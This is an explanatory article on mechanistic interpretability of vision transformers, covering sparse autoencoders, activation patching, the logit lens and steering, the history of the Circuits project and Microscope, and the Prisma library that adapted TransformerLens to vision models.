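# How open tools, shared sparse autoencoders and workshops rebuilt vision mechanistic interpretability after 2023

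## What is mechanistic interpretability of vision models?

Mechanistic interpretability of vision models is the study of what the internal components of image-processing neural networks represent and compute. Researchers test an explanation by changing a value inside the network and checking whether the output shifts as the explanation predicts. A model may label a photograph "tabby cat" because of the ears and stripes, or because of the sofa, if many cats in its training images sat on sofas. Its accuracy looks the same either way until it is tested on images of cats in other places, such as on a lawn.

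To look inside a vision model, researchers need software that can interrupt it partway through a run. They often also need a second network that breaks the model's internal values into recognisable parts. Both are easiest to follow with an example, such as a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a tabby cat entering the image model CLIP ViT-B/32.

### A photograph inside a vision transformer

CLIP ViT-B/32 is an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector (an ordered list of numbers). Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI alongside a text encoder and described the training in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). "ViT" stands for vision transformer, "B" stands for the Base size, and "32" is the width of each square image patch in pixels.

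*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the design of the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. An image of height H and width W gives HW/P² patches of side P. Here the image is 224 × 224 pixels and P is 32, which gives 49 patches in a 7 by 7 grid. Each patch holds 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and a learned matrix turns these into a vector of 768 numbers called the patch token.

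The model then puts one more vector at the front of the sequence, the CLS token (short for "class"). This token gathers information about the whole image instead of representing one patch, and its starting values are the same for every photograph. The model also adds a learned position vector to each token. Without it, shuffling the patches would not change the result. The photograph is now 50 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 38,400 numbers in total.

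Those vectors pass through 12 layers, each of which pairs an attention layer with an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens, by adding to each token a weighted mix of what all 50 contain. The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time, expanding its vector to 3,072 hidden units, the neurons, and compressing the result back to 768 numbers. Neither part overwrites what was there before. With z for the whole set of 50 vectors, and leaving out a rescaling before each step, one layer computes:

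z′ = z + Attention(z)

z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

After the last layer, each token's vector is the sum of its starting value and 24 additions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to, but that does no processing itself. They wrote about language models, but the equations of a vision transformer have the same form.

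An attention layer in ViT-B/32 has 12 heads that run in parallel with separate weights, and the layer's output is the sum of their contributions. A researcher can therefore isolate what head 7 of layer 9 added to the CLS token for this image of a cat.

### Captions in CLIP, and their absence in DINO

The image encoder's output uses only the CLS token from the last layer. A final matrix reduces that token's vector from 768 numbers to 512, and the text encoder also turns a caption into 512 numbers. CLIP compares the two vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Radford and colleagues trained the model on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Training raised the similarity of the true pairs in each batch and lowered that of the roughly one billion wrong pairings.

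Classification uses the same comparison. A researcher writes a caption for each candidate label, usually "A photo of a {label}.", and picks the caption closest to the photograph. Suppose, for illustration, that the similarities are 0.28 for "tabby cat", 0.25 for "border collie" and 0.20 for "banana". CLIP multiplies these by a learned factor, capped at 100, and converts them to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. At a factor of 100, the gap of 0.03 between cat and collie becomes odds of about 20 to 1, so the cat gets 95%, the collie just under 5% and the banana almost nothing. CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so any phrase can be a candidate.

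DINO is a family of encoders from Meta trained on images alone. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original method, in which two networks of the same architecture receive different crops of one photograph. The "teacher" receives only large crops, while the "student" also receives small ones, which may show just an ear. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's, and two corrections to the teacher's output (centring and sharpening) prevent the networks from producing the same output for every image.

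DINO also has a CLS token, but it has no label or caption attached. A researcher who finds an interesting direction in CLIP's output can use the text encoder to look for matching words, but in DINO they have to examine example images or train a separate classifier. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) narrows this gap somewhat by aligning the model with text, though only after the training on images is over.

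### Why single neurons are hard to read

The image model ViT-B/32 has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Many neurons in image models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

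The usual explanation is superposition, which means storing more concepts than there are dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that, by the pigeonhole principle, a model that represents more concepts than it has neurons can't have a separate neuron for each. The concepts have to share neurons, and each becomes a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons.

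In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) train a network to represent five concepts in only two dimensions. If all the concepts occur often, the network represents the two most important and drops the other three, but if each is absent 90% of the time, it represents all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. The concepts then interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along a neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, even though the neighbouring concept is absent. A threshold can filter out these false readings as long as few concepts occur together. Larger vectors can represent far more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

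Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each requiring a different prediction. If the neuron fires for A alone, the average cross-entropy loss (a standard penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training to minimise the loss favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

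The residual stream is even harder to interpret one coordinate at a time. Rotating its 768 coordinates and adjusting every matrix that reads or writes them would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no particular reason for coordinate 212 to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for places such as the MLP's hidden units, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately.

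### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a shallow network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. With the letters simplified, an input vector x passes through two steps:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

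x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. E is a matrix with one row per feature, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, z, lists how strongly each feature is active. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each weighted by its activation in z. The dictionary has many more features than the input has numbers. For instance, *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trains SAEs that turn the 768 numbers of a token into 49,152 features. The two matrices of one such SAE hold about 75 million weights, nearly as many as the 86 million parameters of a whole ViT-Base model.

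Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. With 49,152 features for 768 numbers, an SAE could reproduce x in endless ways, most of them with thousands of features active at once. The penalty favours solutions that use few features. Increasing λ reduces the number of active features but makes the copy less accurate.

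The penalty also shrinks all activations toward zero, including those that should be large. The Top-K variant avoids this by using the reconstruction error alone as its loss. Its encoder keeps the k largest entries of E(x − b) and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active features directly instead of searching for a good λ.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels. A researcher names each feature afterwards, typically by looking at the images that activate it most, and a good name may not exist. The method also assumes that concepts are single directions. Some have a more complicated geometry, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, although sparse coding can still pick out local pieces of it. A related network, the transcoder, learns to predict a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the values at one place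 in the network.

An invented SAE with six features shows how researchers measure the result. Four tokens from the cat photograph pass through it:

| Token | Active features | Squared distance from the average vector | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with an ear | fur, whisker | 10 | 1 |
| Patch with the flank | fur | 6 | 1 |
| Patch with the lawn | grass | 8 | 2 |
| CLS | fur, whisker, grass, outdoors | 16 | 4 |

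L0 is the average number of features active on one token. The table has eight activations over four tokens, so L0 is 2. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the original vectors that the reconstruction keeps. It is calculated by comparing the SAE's total error with that of a baseline that always returns the average vector. Here the SAE's error is 8 and the baseline's is 40. The SAE's error is one fifth of the baseline's, so explained variance is 80%.

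The other two features, "lettering" and a sixth with no name yet, did not activate. That alone is not a problem, since the photograph contains no text. "Lettering" may activate on the next picture of a shop sign, but if the sixth feature never activates on any image, it is a dead feature and takes up space in the dictionary without being used. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, which for ViT-B/32 would be 200,000 photographs. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains how this can happen. The encoder's value for the feature may be negative on every input, so that ReLU always sets it to zero, or in a Top-K SAE it may never rank among the k largest. Common remedies include resetting a dead feature's weights during training and adding a loss term that gives dead features something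 to reconstruct.

A dictionary can score well on these measures without having meaningful features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active feature, by having an entry for each possible vector, but it would explain nothing. Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. The score known as cross-entropy recovered is based on this test.

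### Reading and changing values during a run

Ordinary code for CLIP's image encoder takes in pixels and returns 512 numbers. It computes a new set of 38,400 residual-stream values at every layer and, in normal use, discards them once the next layer has used them. For speed, the code also usually merges the outputs of the 12 attention heads in one matrix multiplication, so no variable holds a single head's contribution. Interpretability software adds hooks, which are named points in the code where a researcher can read or change a value during a run. The Prisma toolkit's HookedViT class adds them to vision transformers.

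**Activation patching** copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. A researcher runs the model on a photograph of a border collie and stores its internal values. The researcher then runs the model on the cat photograph, but replaces the CLS token's 768 numbers after layer 9 with those from the collie before running the last three layers. If "border collie" now scores higher than "tabby cat", the copied vector carried information that distinguishes the two animals. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the later layers may have recovered information about the cat from the patch tokens, which weren't replaced. Testing every token after every layer takes 50 × 12 = 600 runs. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects from gradients. Activation patching needs one hook to read values in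 the first run and another to write them in the second, so it can't be done through a function that accepts only pixels.

**The logit lens** applies the model's final output step to an intermediate value. "Logits" are the raw scores that a classifier produces before it turns them into probabilities. CLIP has no built-in list of classes, so the researcher takes the CLS vector after layer 6, for example, applies the final rescaling and the matrix that shortens it to 512 numbers, and compares the result with a set of captions. The result is what CLIP would output if layers 7 to 12 added nothing. The same operation works on any of the 49 patch tokens, so it can give separate readings for the ear and the lawn. Training fitted that matrix only to CLS vectors from layer 12, so a nonsensical reading at layer 2 may mean that the information is missing, or only that it is in a form the matrix does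 not fit. The lens requires reading the model's internal values but not changing them. The researcher still needs the intermediate vector and a way to run the model's last step on its own, and the usual function that takes an image and returns a vector provides neither.

**Steering** raises or suppresses a feature during a run in order to change the output. Suppose someone has written the word "tiger" across the cat photograph and CLIP now prefers the tiger caption. A researcher with a suitable SAE can look for a feature that responds to lettering, set its activation to zero, and see whether the cat comes back. If the feature has activation a and direction d, and the researcher wants strength s, the new vector is

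x + (s − a)d

This form preserves everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Writing back the reconstruction alone would mix the SAE's errors into the effect. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) change a feature's activation across all patches and compare CLIP's probabilities over a vocabulary of thousands of words before and after. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers only the CLS token, using a Top-K SAE.

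Steering tests how the rest of the model uses a feature, which a gallery of top images cannot show. However, a very large steering strength s may produce a vector unlike any the later layers received in training, and a feature that appears to do nothing when steered may work only in combination with others. Steering is also the most demanding method to implement, because the code has to take out the vector between two layers, run the SAE on it, and put back an altered version for the remaining layers to process.

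## What was left of vision interpretability when the main labs moved to language models?

The best-known early project in mechanistic interpretability was Circuits, a study of an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing in March 2020. By the end of 2021, Olah was studying language models at a new company, Anthropic, and the journal that had published the Circuits articles was on hiatus. Much of the research on interpreting vision models still continued in universities, mostly with other methods and under other names.

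### The Circuits project

The classifier was InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Such networks slide small learned filters across the picture and have no patch tokens or attention layers. Each neuron is applied at every position but counted only once. Distill, the online journal that published the project, gave the total as around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one at a time.

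The first article, *Zoom In*, appeared on 10 March 2020, and the series had nine articles by April 2021. Most dealt with one family of neurons or one pattern in the weights. In the article on curves, the researchers worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then tested their account by hand-building a network that did the same job. Anyone could propose an article through an open Slack channel, and newcomers could ask there for a small project.

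The group then turned to CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reported neurons that respond to an idea in several forms. Olah described some of them in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. One neuron responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "banana". About 5% of the model's last layer deals with geography, which Olah would never have guessed. The neurons that respond to text also pointed to a weakness. When the researchers stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod.

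### Who left, and why

Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, so he had left before the CLIP paper came out on 4 March 2021. On 22 December 2021, Elhage and colleagues published Anthropic's first paper in the Circuits style. They studied language transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and introduced the view of the residual stream that vision researchers later adopted.

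The original group did not move to Anthropic together. Distill credits nine people with the Circuits series, and only one of them, Olah, is among the Anthropic paper's 25 authors. Four of the nine still listed OpenAI as their affiliation on the CLIP paper. A fifth, Shan Carter, was at the company Observable and later joined Olah's team, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

The shift from vision to language models extended beyond the researchers who left OpenAI. Gabriel Goh, who led the CLIP study, stayed at OpenAI and co-wrote its 2024 paper on scaling sparse autoencoders, which trained them on language models. In May 2023 OpenAI published a method that uses GPT-4 to describe what individual neurons in GPT-2 respond to, as Simon Willison noted in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Google DeepMind also had a language model interpretability team. Neel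 Nanda, who co-wrote Anthropic's first Circuits paper, was about to join it when Filan (2023) interviewed him.

The people who moved to language models gave safety-related reasons. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei describes the focus on language as a deliberate decision made when the company was founded. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models were coming into wide use, that users kept discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful abilities in them, and that nobody had yet attempted for transformers what Circuits had attempted for vision.

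Olah told 80,000 Hours that large models behave differently from small ones, so safety researchers need to work on the largest. He said that researchers who wait for other people's models work one to three years behind. He also worried about whether the Circuits approach would scale. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

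He thought that a careful person could find something new in almost any neural network, including a vision model, though he expected progress on language models to matter more.

The journal stopped for unrelated reasons. On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might be extended indefinitely. The editors were volunteers, several had burned out, and some early articles had taken more than 50 hours of their help. They also disliked mentoring authors whose work they might then reject, and they had come to doubt that such articles needed a journal. They did not say that vision research had become less interesting, and they allowed existing series to continue.

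Even so, the hiatus affected vision and language differently. Anthropic's team explains on the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that it would previously have submitted its work to Distill, but built its own website instead. The language research therefore had a new place to publish straight away, although one company owned it. Distill's editors had valued the journal partly because it didn't belong to any single institution. The vision series, whose last article Anthropic dates to April 2021, had no comparable successor.

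### Lucid and Microscope

The Circuits researchers relied on two public tools. One was Lucid, an open-source library for making neural networks easier to interpret (KDnuggets, *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons*, 2020). Its main technique, feature visualization, starts with a noisy image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one neuron's activation, which produces a picture of what activates the neuron, such as a pattern of wheels.

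OpenAI Microscope, a website launched in April 2020, provided precomputed results of such work. It covered every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models, according to InfoQ (2020). A visitor could look up a neuron and see its feature visualization, the photographs that activated it most, and often a plot of its responses to artificial images.

OpenAI illustrated the site's purpose with a hypothetical researcher who claims that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from the previous layer. Anyone who doubts the claim can look up all three neurons on the site. In a statement quoted by Analytics India Magazine, OpenAI said the site's main value was in providing "persistent, shared artefacts" for comparing models over a long period. Researchers later gave much the same reason for publishing trained sparse autoencoders.

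Microscope, however, was a reference work and did not allow experiments. A visitor could not put in a new photograph, or switch off the wheel detector to see whether the car detector still responded. Lucid could run the network, but it was written for TensorFlow 1, the first version of Google's machine learning framework, and its developers never converted it to TensorFlow 2. Meanwhile, much of the research community was moving to a rival framework, PyTorch, which OpenAI itself used for its public release of CLIP. Swee Kiat Lim, one of the nine Circuits contributors, rewrote Lucid for PyTorch under the name Lucent. Lucent preserved the technique but did not extend Microscope's collection to newer models.

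OpenAI also stopped updating *clip-featurevis* (2021), the code that reproduces some of the CLIP paper's diagrams, on 21 March 2021, 17 days after the paper was published. The repository contained only about 8 kilobytes of code for a fixed set of pictures, so it may have needed little maintenance. By April 2025 other users had copied it 71 times, but nobody had turned it into a general tool for studying CLIP.

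Vision researchers would have needed new software even if the old tools had been better maintained, because the models were changing. Vision transformers have attention heads and a residual stream, which InceptionV1 lacks, and a gallery with one picture per neuron shows neither. Elhage and colleagues found that they had to approach transformers quite differently from InceptionV1, even in models with only one or two layers.

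### The tools that language researchers built

In December 2021, Anthropic published a description of Garcon, an internal tool it had built for looking inside large models. After leaving the company, Nanda worked independently on resources to help the field grow, including TransformerLens, a free library released in 2022 with an interface inspired by Garcon's.

TransformerLens loads many open language models into one standard layout, with hooks that have the same names in the same places. A researcher who has written an activation patching experiment for GPT-2 can therefore often repeat it on another model by changing little more than the model's name. Without the library, the researcher would have to adapt each model's original code first. TransformerLens can also store all the intermediate values from a run with a single command.

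SAEs became popular in late 2023, and software for them followed. In 2024 Joseph Bloom published trained SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 Small. SAELens, a library that Bloom also worked on, helps researchers train and analyse SAEs. OpenAI released code for training the Top-K variant, and the non-profit research group EleutherAI extended it. Also in 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

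Together, these projects let a student download a language model, attach somebody else's SAE to layer 6, find a feature and suppress it without training anything. Other people were studying the same features, so they could check the student's results, much as Microscope's designers had intended for individual neurons. Olah had told 80,000 Hours that interpretability suits researchers with small budgets, since one organization can train a model and many others can study it. TransformerLens and the shared SAEs made this practical for language models.

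When Joseph and colleagues introduced the Prisma toolkit in 2025, they knew of no other open-source toolkit made specifically for mechanistic interpretability of vision models. They blamed the field's slow progress partly on this lack of tools and trained weights. As developers of a new toolkit, they had an interest in describing a gap. Vision researchers could already use general libraries such as NNsight, which reads and changes a model's internal values but was not designed around vision. Researchers still lacked a common starting point, with vision models already loaded, hooks already named and SAEs already trained.

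### The vision research that continued

University groups were already studying the insides of vision models before Circuits, and they did not depend on OpenAI's tools. In 2017 David Bau, Antonio Torralba and colleagues at MIT published *Network Dissection*, a method for labeling neurons automatically. It uses pictures in which people have marked the exact area of each object, material or texture. If a neuron is active mainly in the areas marked "wheel", the method labels it a wheel detector and scores the match by how much the neuron's active areas overlap with the marked ones.

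This approach can find only concepts that somebody has marked in advance. Several later projects from MIT tried to remove that limit. MILAN writes a short description of a neuron in ordinary language, and the 2024 system MAIA uses a multimodal language model to design and run experiments on a neuron. Another project, FIND, tests such methods on artificial functions whose correct description is known, because nobody can look up the true meaning of a neuron in a real network.

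CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng at the University of California San Diego introduced in 2022, labels neurons without using hand-marked images. It runs a set of images through the network under study and records how strongly a neuron responds to each. CLIP then scores the same images against a long list of words. If the neuron responds most to the images that CLIP scores highly for "striped", it gets that label. The network under study needs no captions, but the label can only be as good as the word list and CLIP's scores.

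In Germany, researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and their colleagues developed concept relevance propagation, published in 2023. An ordinary heatmap marks the parts of a photograph that influenced a classifier's answer. Concept relevance propagation traces the answer back through one chosen internal unit at a time, producing a separate heatmap for each concept. For a photograph of a cat, one map might highlight the fur and another the ears. Sebastian Lapuschkin, one of the method's developers, later co-authored Prisma.

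Other academics borrowed methods from language research. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023), applied what is in effect the logit lens to seven vision transformers trained to classify images. Unlike CLIP, these models have a fixed list of classes and a final matrix that gives each class a score. In normal use only the CLS token passes through that matrix, and in one of the seven an average over the tokens takes its place. The researchers also put individual patch tokens through it, and ranked the classes for each patch. With n classes, a patch scores

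r = 1 − (number of classes ranked above the correct one) / n

A patch scores 1 if the correct class ranks first. If 10 of 1,000 classes rank above it, the patch scores 0.99. In a ViT-B/32 trained for classification, 60.73% of patches in the last layer scored exactly 1, even though the model was never trained to classify individual patches.

Vilas and colleagues then blocked attention between patches, so that no patch could use information from another. The figure fell to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Blocking attention from the patches to the CLS token made no difference. The class information in the patches therefore comes from exchange between patches rather than from the CLS token.

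In a further test that bears on the problem of the cat and the sofa, the researchers removed from the input every patch that showed the labelled object. The correct class still ranked first for 38.68% of the remaining background patches, down from 56.24% before the removal. This fits a model that has learned which surroundings usually go with a class.

TEXTSPAN, by Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt, uses CLIP's shared space for images and text, which language models do not have. Their paper, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2024), breaks the image encoder's output into a sum of contributions from its layers and attention heads. The method collects one head's contributions over many images and searches a large bank of text descriptions for the one whose direction accounts for the most variation among them. It then removes that direction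 and searches again until it has a short list of descriptions for the head.

Many heads had a recognisable speciality. The descriptions for one head were mostly about shapes, while those for others were mostly about colours or places. The researchers tested these labels on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, where CLIP tends to confuse water birds with land birds because it relies on the scenery. CLIP made fewer of these mistakes after they removed the contributions of heads associated with location. TEXTSPAN needs a model trained with captions, so it can't be applied directly to DINO.

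### What shrank

I'll take publications first.

 

Research on vision interpretability continued after 2021. In a funding proposal on Manifund, the organisers of a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision cited 21 works, 14 of them from 2022 to 2024. They chose the list to show that the subject was active, so it cannot establish a trend, and no count of papers before and after 2021 is available.

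It is harder to judge how many people still worked on vision interpretability. The organisers thought the vision community was "relatively smaller" than the language one and that most interpretability research was shifting to language. That is only an impression, and the vision community may still have been growing, but more slowly than the language one. Some researchers certainly changed subject, including some outside the companies. Bau, who led Network Dissection, went on to work on language models as well, and the Bau Lab course notes teach the line of research from Circuits to Anthropic's transformer papers.

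Vision interpretability most clearly lost its shared tools and shared identity. In 2020 a newcomer could browse Microscope, run Lucid, join the Slack channel and propose an article to Distill. By 2023 the academic groups were publishing good work, but usually with separate code for each method. Vilas and colleagues, for instance, released a repository for their own experiments.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" had also shifted towards language models. In 2021 Olah used it for the study of circuits in vision models, but Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* focused on transformer language models. Some vision researchers, including Vilas and colleagues, kept the term, while many others worked under the heading of explainable AI. The Manifund proposal mentions the third workshop on explainable AI for computer vision, but the applicants knew of no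 earlier workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a vision conference. Vision research had continued without shared tools or a common name, so "rebuilding" is a fair description only of those two things.

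## How was a language-model library adapted to vision transformers?

Prisma is an open-source Python library for reading and changing the internal values of vision transformers. Its design follows TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's library for language models. Sonia Joseph created Prisma in Blake Richards's lab at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, with guidance from Nanda. Joseph announced it on 13 March 2024 in the forum post *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*.

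The code is a little older than the announcement, and the repository's suggested citation is dated 2023. *Vit-prisma*, the security company Safety's page on the package, reproduces the release notes for version 0.1.0, which describe it as a snapshot before a rebuild into "a vision analog of HookedTransformer", the central class of TransformerLens. According to Safety, version 0.1.4 followed on 10 March 2024, three days before the announcement. That version's README, *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library*, still listed the interpretability tools as "coming soon".

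Joseph started with vision transformers because they are so similar in architecture to language transformers that many existing techniques carry over. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps, would have required a larger conceptual leap.

### How HookedViT works

Prisma's central class, HookedViT, loads the weights of a pretrained model. The weights can come from timm (a widely used collection of PyTorch image models), OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP), or the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

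These collections name and arrange the same weights differently. Each attention layer in a ViT-B/32, for example, has query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to each other token, and a value matrix, which determines what the tokens pass on. The timm library stacks all three in one matrix of 2,304 × 768 numbers, while Hugging Face's standard ViT code stores three separate matrices of 768 × 768. HookedViT converts either form into the TransformerLens arrangement, where the query, key and value matrices each become a block of 12 × 768 × 64 numbers, for 12 heads, 768 inputs and 64 outputs per head. The numbers can stay the same, but researchers can now select a single head, such as head 4, by its index.

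HookedViT then uses these weights in its own version of the transformer, which has a hook after each important step. The hook names follow TransformerLens. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream entering the first layer, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` holds that layer's attention weights. Both libraries count layers and heads from zero, so the last of 12 layers is number 11. An unused hook passes its value on unchanged.

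The following pseudocode copies one head's output from a photograph of a collie into a run on a photograph of a cat:

```
model = load_hooked_vit("vit_base_patch32_224")

# First run: keep the internal values
scores, cache = model.run_with_cache(collie_photo)
saved = cache["blocks.11.attn.hook_z"][token 0, head 4]

# Second run: change one of them
function replace(z):
    z[token 0, head 4] = saved
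    return z

new_scores = model.run_with_hooks(cat_photo,
    at "blocks.11.attn.hook_z" apply replace)
```

The first run returns the class scores and a cache, a dictionary of internal values keyed by hook name. The `hook_z` entry holds each head's result for each token, before the layer's output matrix turns it into an addition to the residual stream. Token 0 is the CLS token, so `saved` contains one head's 64 values for that token. The second run proceeds as usual until it reaches `hook_z`, where the model calls `replace` and continues with the altered value. To switch the head off instead, a researcher only has to change the body of `replace`.

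Caching takes memory, and for a ViT-B/32 the attention weights alone come to 360,000 numbers per image (12 layers × 12 heads × 50 × 50 tokens). With 16-pixel patches, the model has 197 tokens and about 5.6 million attention weights per image.

### What had to change

A language model such as GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. One matrix converts each token into a vector at the start, and another converts the final vector into a score for every token. Researchers can also translate an intermediate vector into words using the second matrix, though the translation may be poor. Vision transformers have no such vocabulary. HookedViT begins with a layer that converts image patches into vectors and, for an ordinary classifier, ends with scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

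Joseph describes those classes as a makeshift dictionary that falls well short of covering visual concepts. A yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and there is no standard list for deciding which label is right. CLIP's captions could be used instead of the fixed list, but this also requires the text encoder. In *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025), a Prisma contributor describes adding a native version of that encoder.

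A vision transformer's inputs are also continuous. GPT-2 represents the word "cat" with the same token vector every time, before adding its position, so a researcher can tabulate what the first layer does with every item in the vocabulary. An image patch hardly ever recurs exactly. Continuous inputs also make controlled comparisons harder. A researcher can change only one name in a sentence, but replacing a cat with a collie in a photograph changes many patches at once, often including those containing its shadow.

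Image classifiers of the kind Prisma first supported also differ from language models in making only one prediction per picture, from the CLS token. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so a text of 50 tokens gives 50 predictions to study.

GPT-style language models also use a causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later ones. With 50 tokens, the mask allows 1,275 of the 2,500 possible connections, while a vision transformer uses all 2,500. Removing the mask takes little code, but it makes experiments harder to interpret. Changing word 20 in a sentence cannot affect how a GPT-style model processes words 1 to 19, but changing one image patch can affect every other token in the next layer, and those tokens can affect the original patch in the layer after that.

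Some findings about language models don't apply directly to vision transformers. An induction head, for instance, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Image patches have no "earlier" or "after" in this sense, and Joseph listed whether vision transformers have an analogue as an open problem.

At launch, Prisma supported a video transformer that Rob Graham had adapted. Its video models now include ViViT, a video classifier from Google, and V-JEPA, which Meta trained to predict the representations of hidden parts of a clip. These models divide a clip into blocks, each covering a small square over several frames. Sixteen frames of 224 × 224 pixels, in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and two frames, give 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 tokens. Once the model has converted the blocks to vectors, it processes them as it would those from a still image, but each head's attention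 pattern has 1,568 × 1,568, or about 2.5 million, entries.

Prisma could load a video transformer, but its roadmap after the launch still listed testing the interpretability methods on that model as unfinished.

### The launch demonstrations

Joseph released three tutorial notebooks with the announcement and used them to present what the post calls preliminary results. The main examples use a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs and represents each image as 50 tokens.

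**The emoji logit lens** applies the logit lens to every patch token and displays the highest-scoring class as an emoji over the patch. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the patches on the cat were labeled "cat" and those on the toilet "toilet". Joseph calls this emergent segmentation, because the model was trained only to give the whole image one correct label.

The maps show that the patch tokens contain class information and that some of it stays close to the object. The post gives no scores comparing the outlines with hand-drawn ones, so their accuracy is unclear. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt had made this comparison for their own method on CLIP, and it outperformed earlier methods. When Vilas and colleagues removed the labelled object, many background patches still gave its class, so a patch marked "cat" may not show any part of a cat.

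The lens also has to assign one of 1,000 classes even when none fits. It labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel" and a group of children "abaya", a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. Joseph suggested that the children's ethnicity may have led to the "abaya" label.

The lens classified the cat as a dog just before layer 9 and as a cat just before layer 10. This might mean that the model identifies an animal first and its species later. But the lens gave poor results in early layers, which surprised both Joseph and a commenter on the post. Joseph replied that the layers might not share the same basis vectors and that the results "may be misleading". A tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each layer, was suggested as a check. If the tuned lens finds "cat" before layer 9, the apparent switch from dog to cat came from the measuring method.

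**Direct logit attribution** divides a class score among the parts of the network. It relies on the fact that the final CLS vector is a sum. If uᵢ is one part's addition to that vector and w is the direction that the classifier uses for "tabby cat", then, leaving out constants,

score = Σ (w · uᵢ) / s

where s is the final rescaling, held at its value from the actual run. A head with a positive term pushes directly toward "tabby cat". In the demonstration, the scores for tabby and collie separated from the score for banana at the eighth layer. The method misses indirect effects. An early head that supplies information to a later one may have a term near zero and still be essential.

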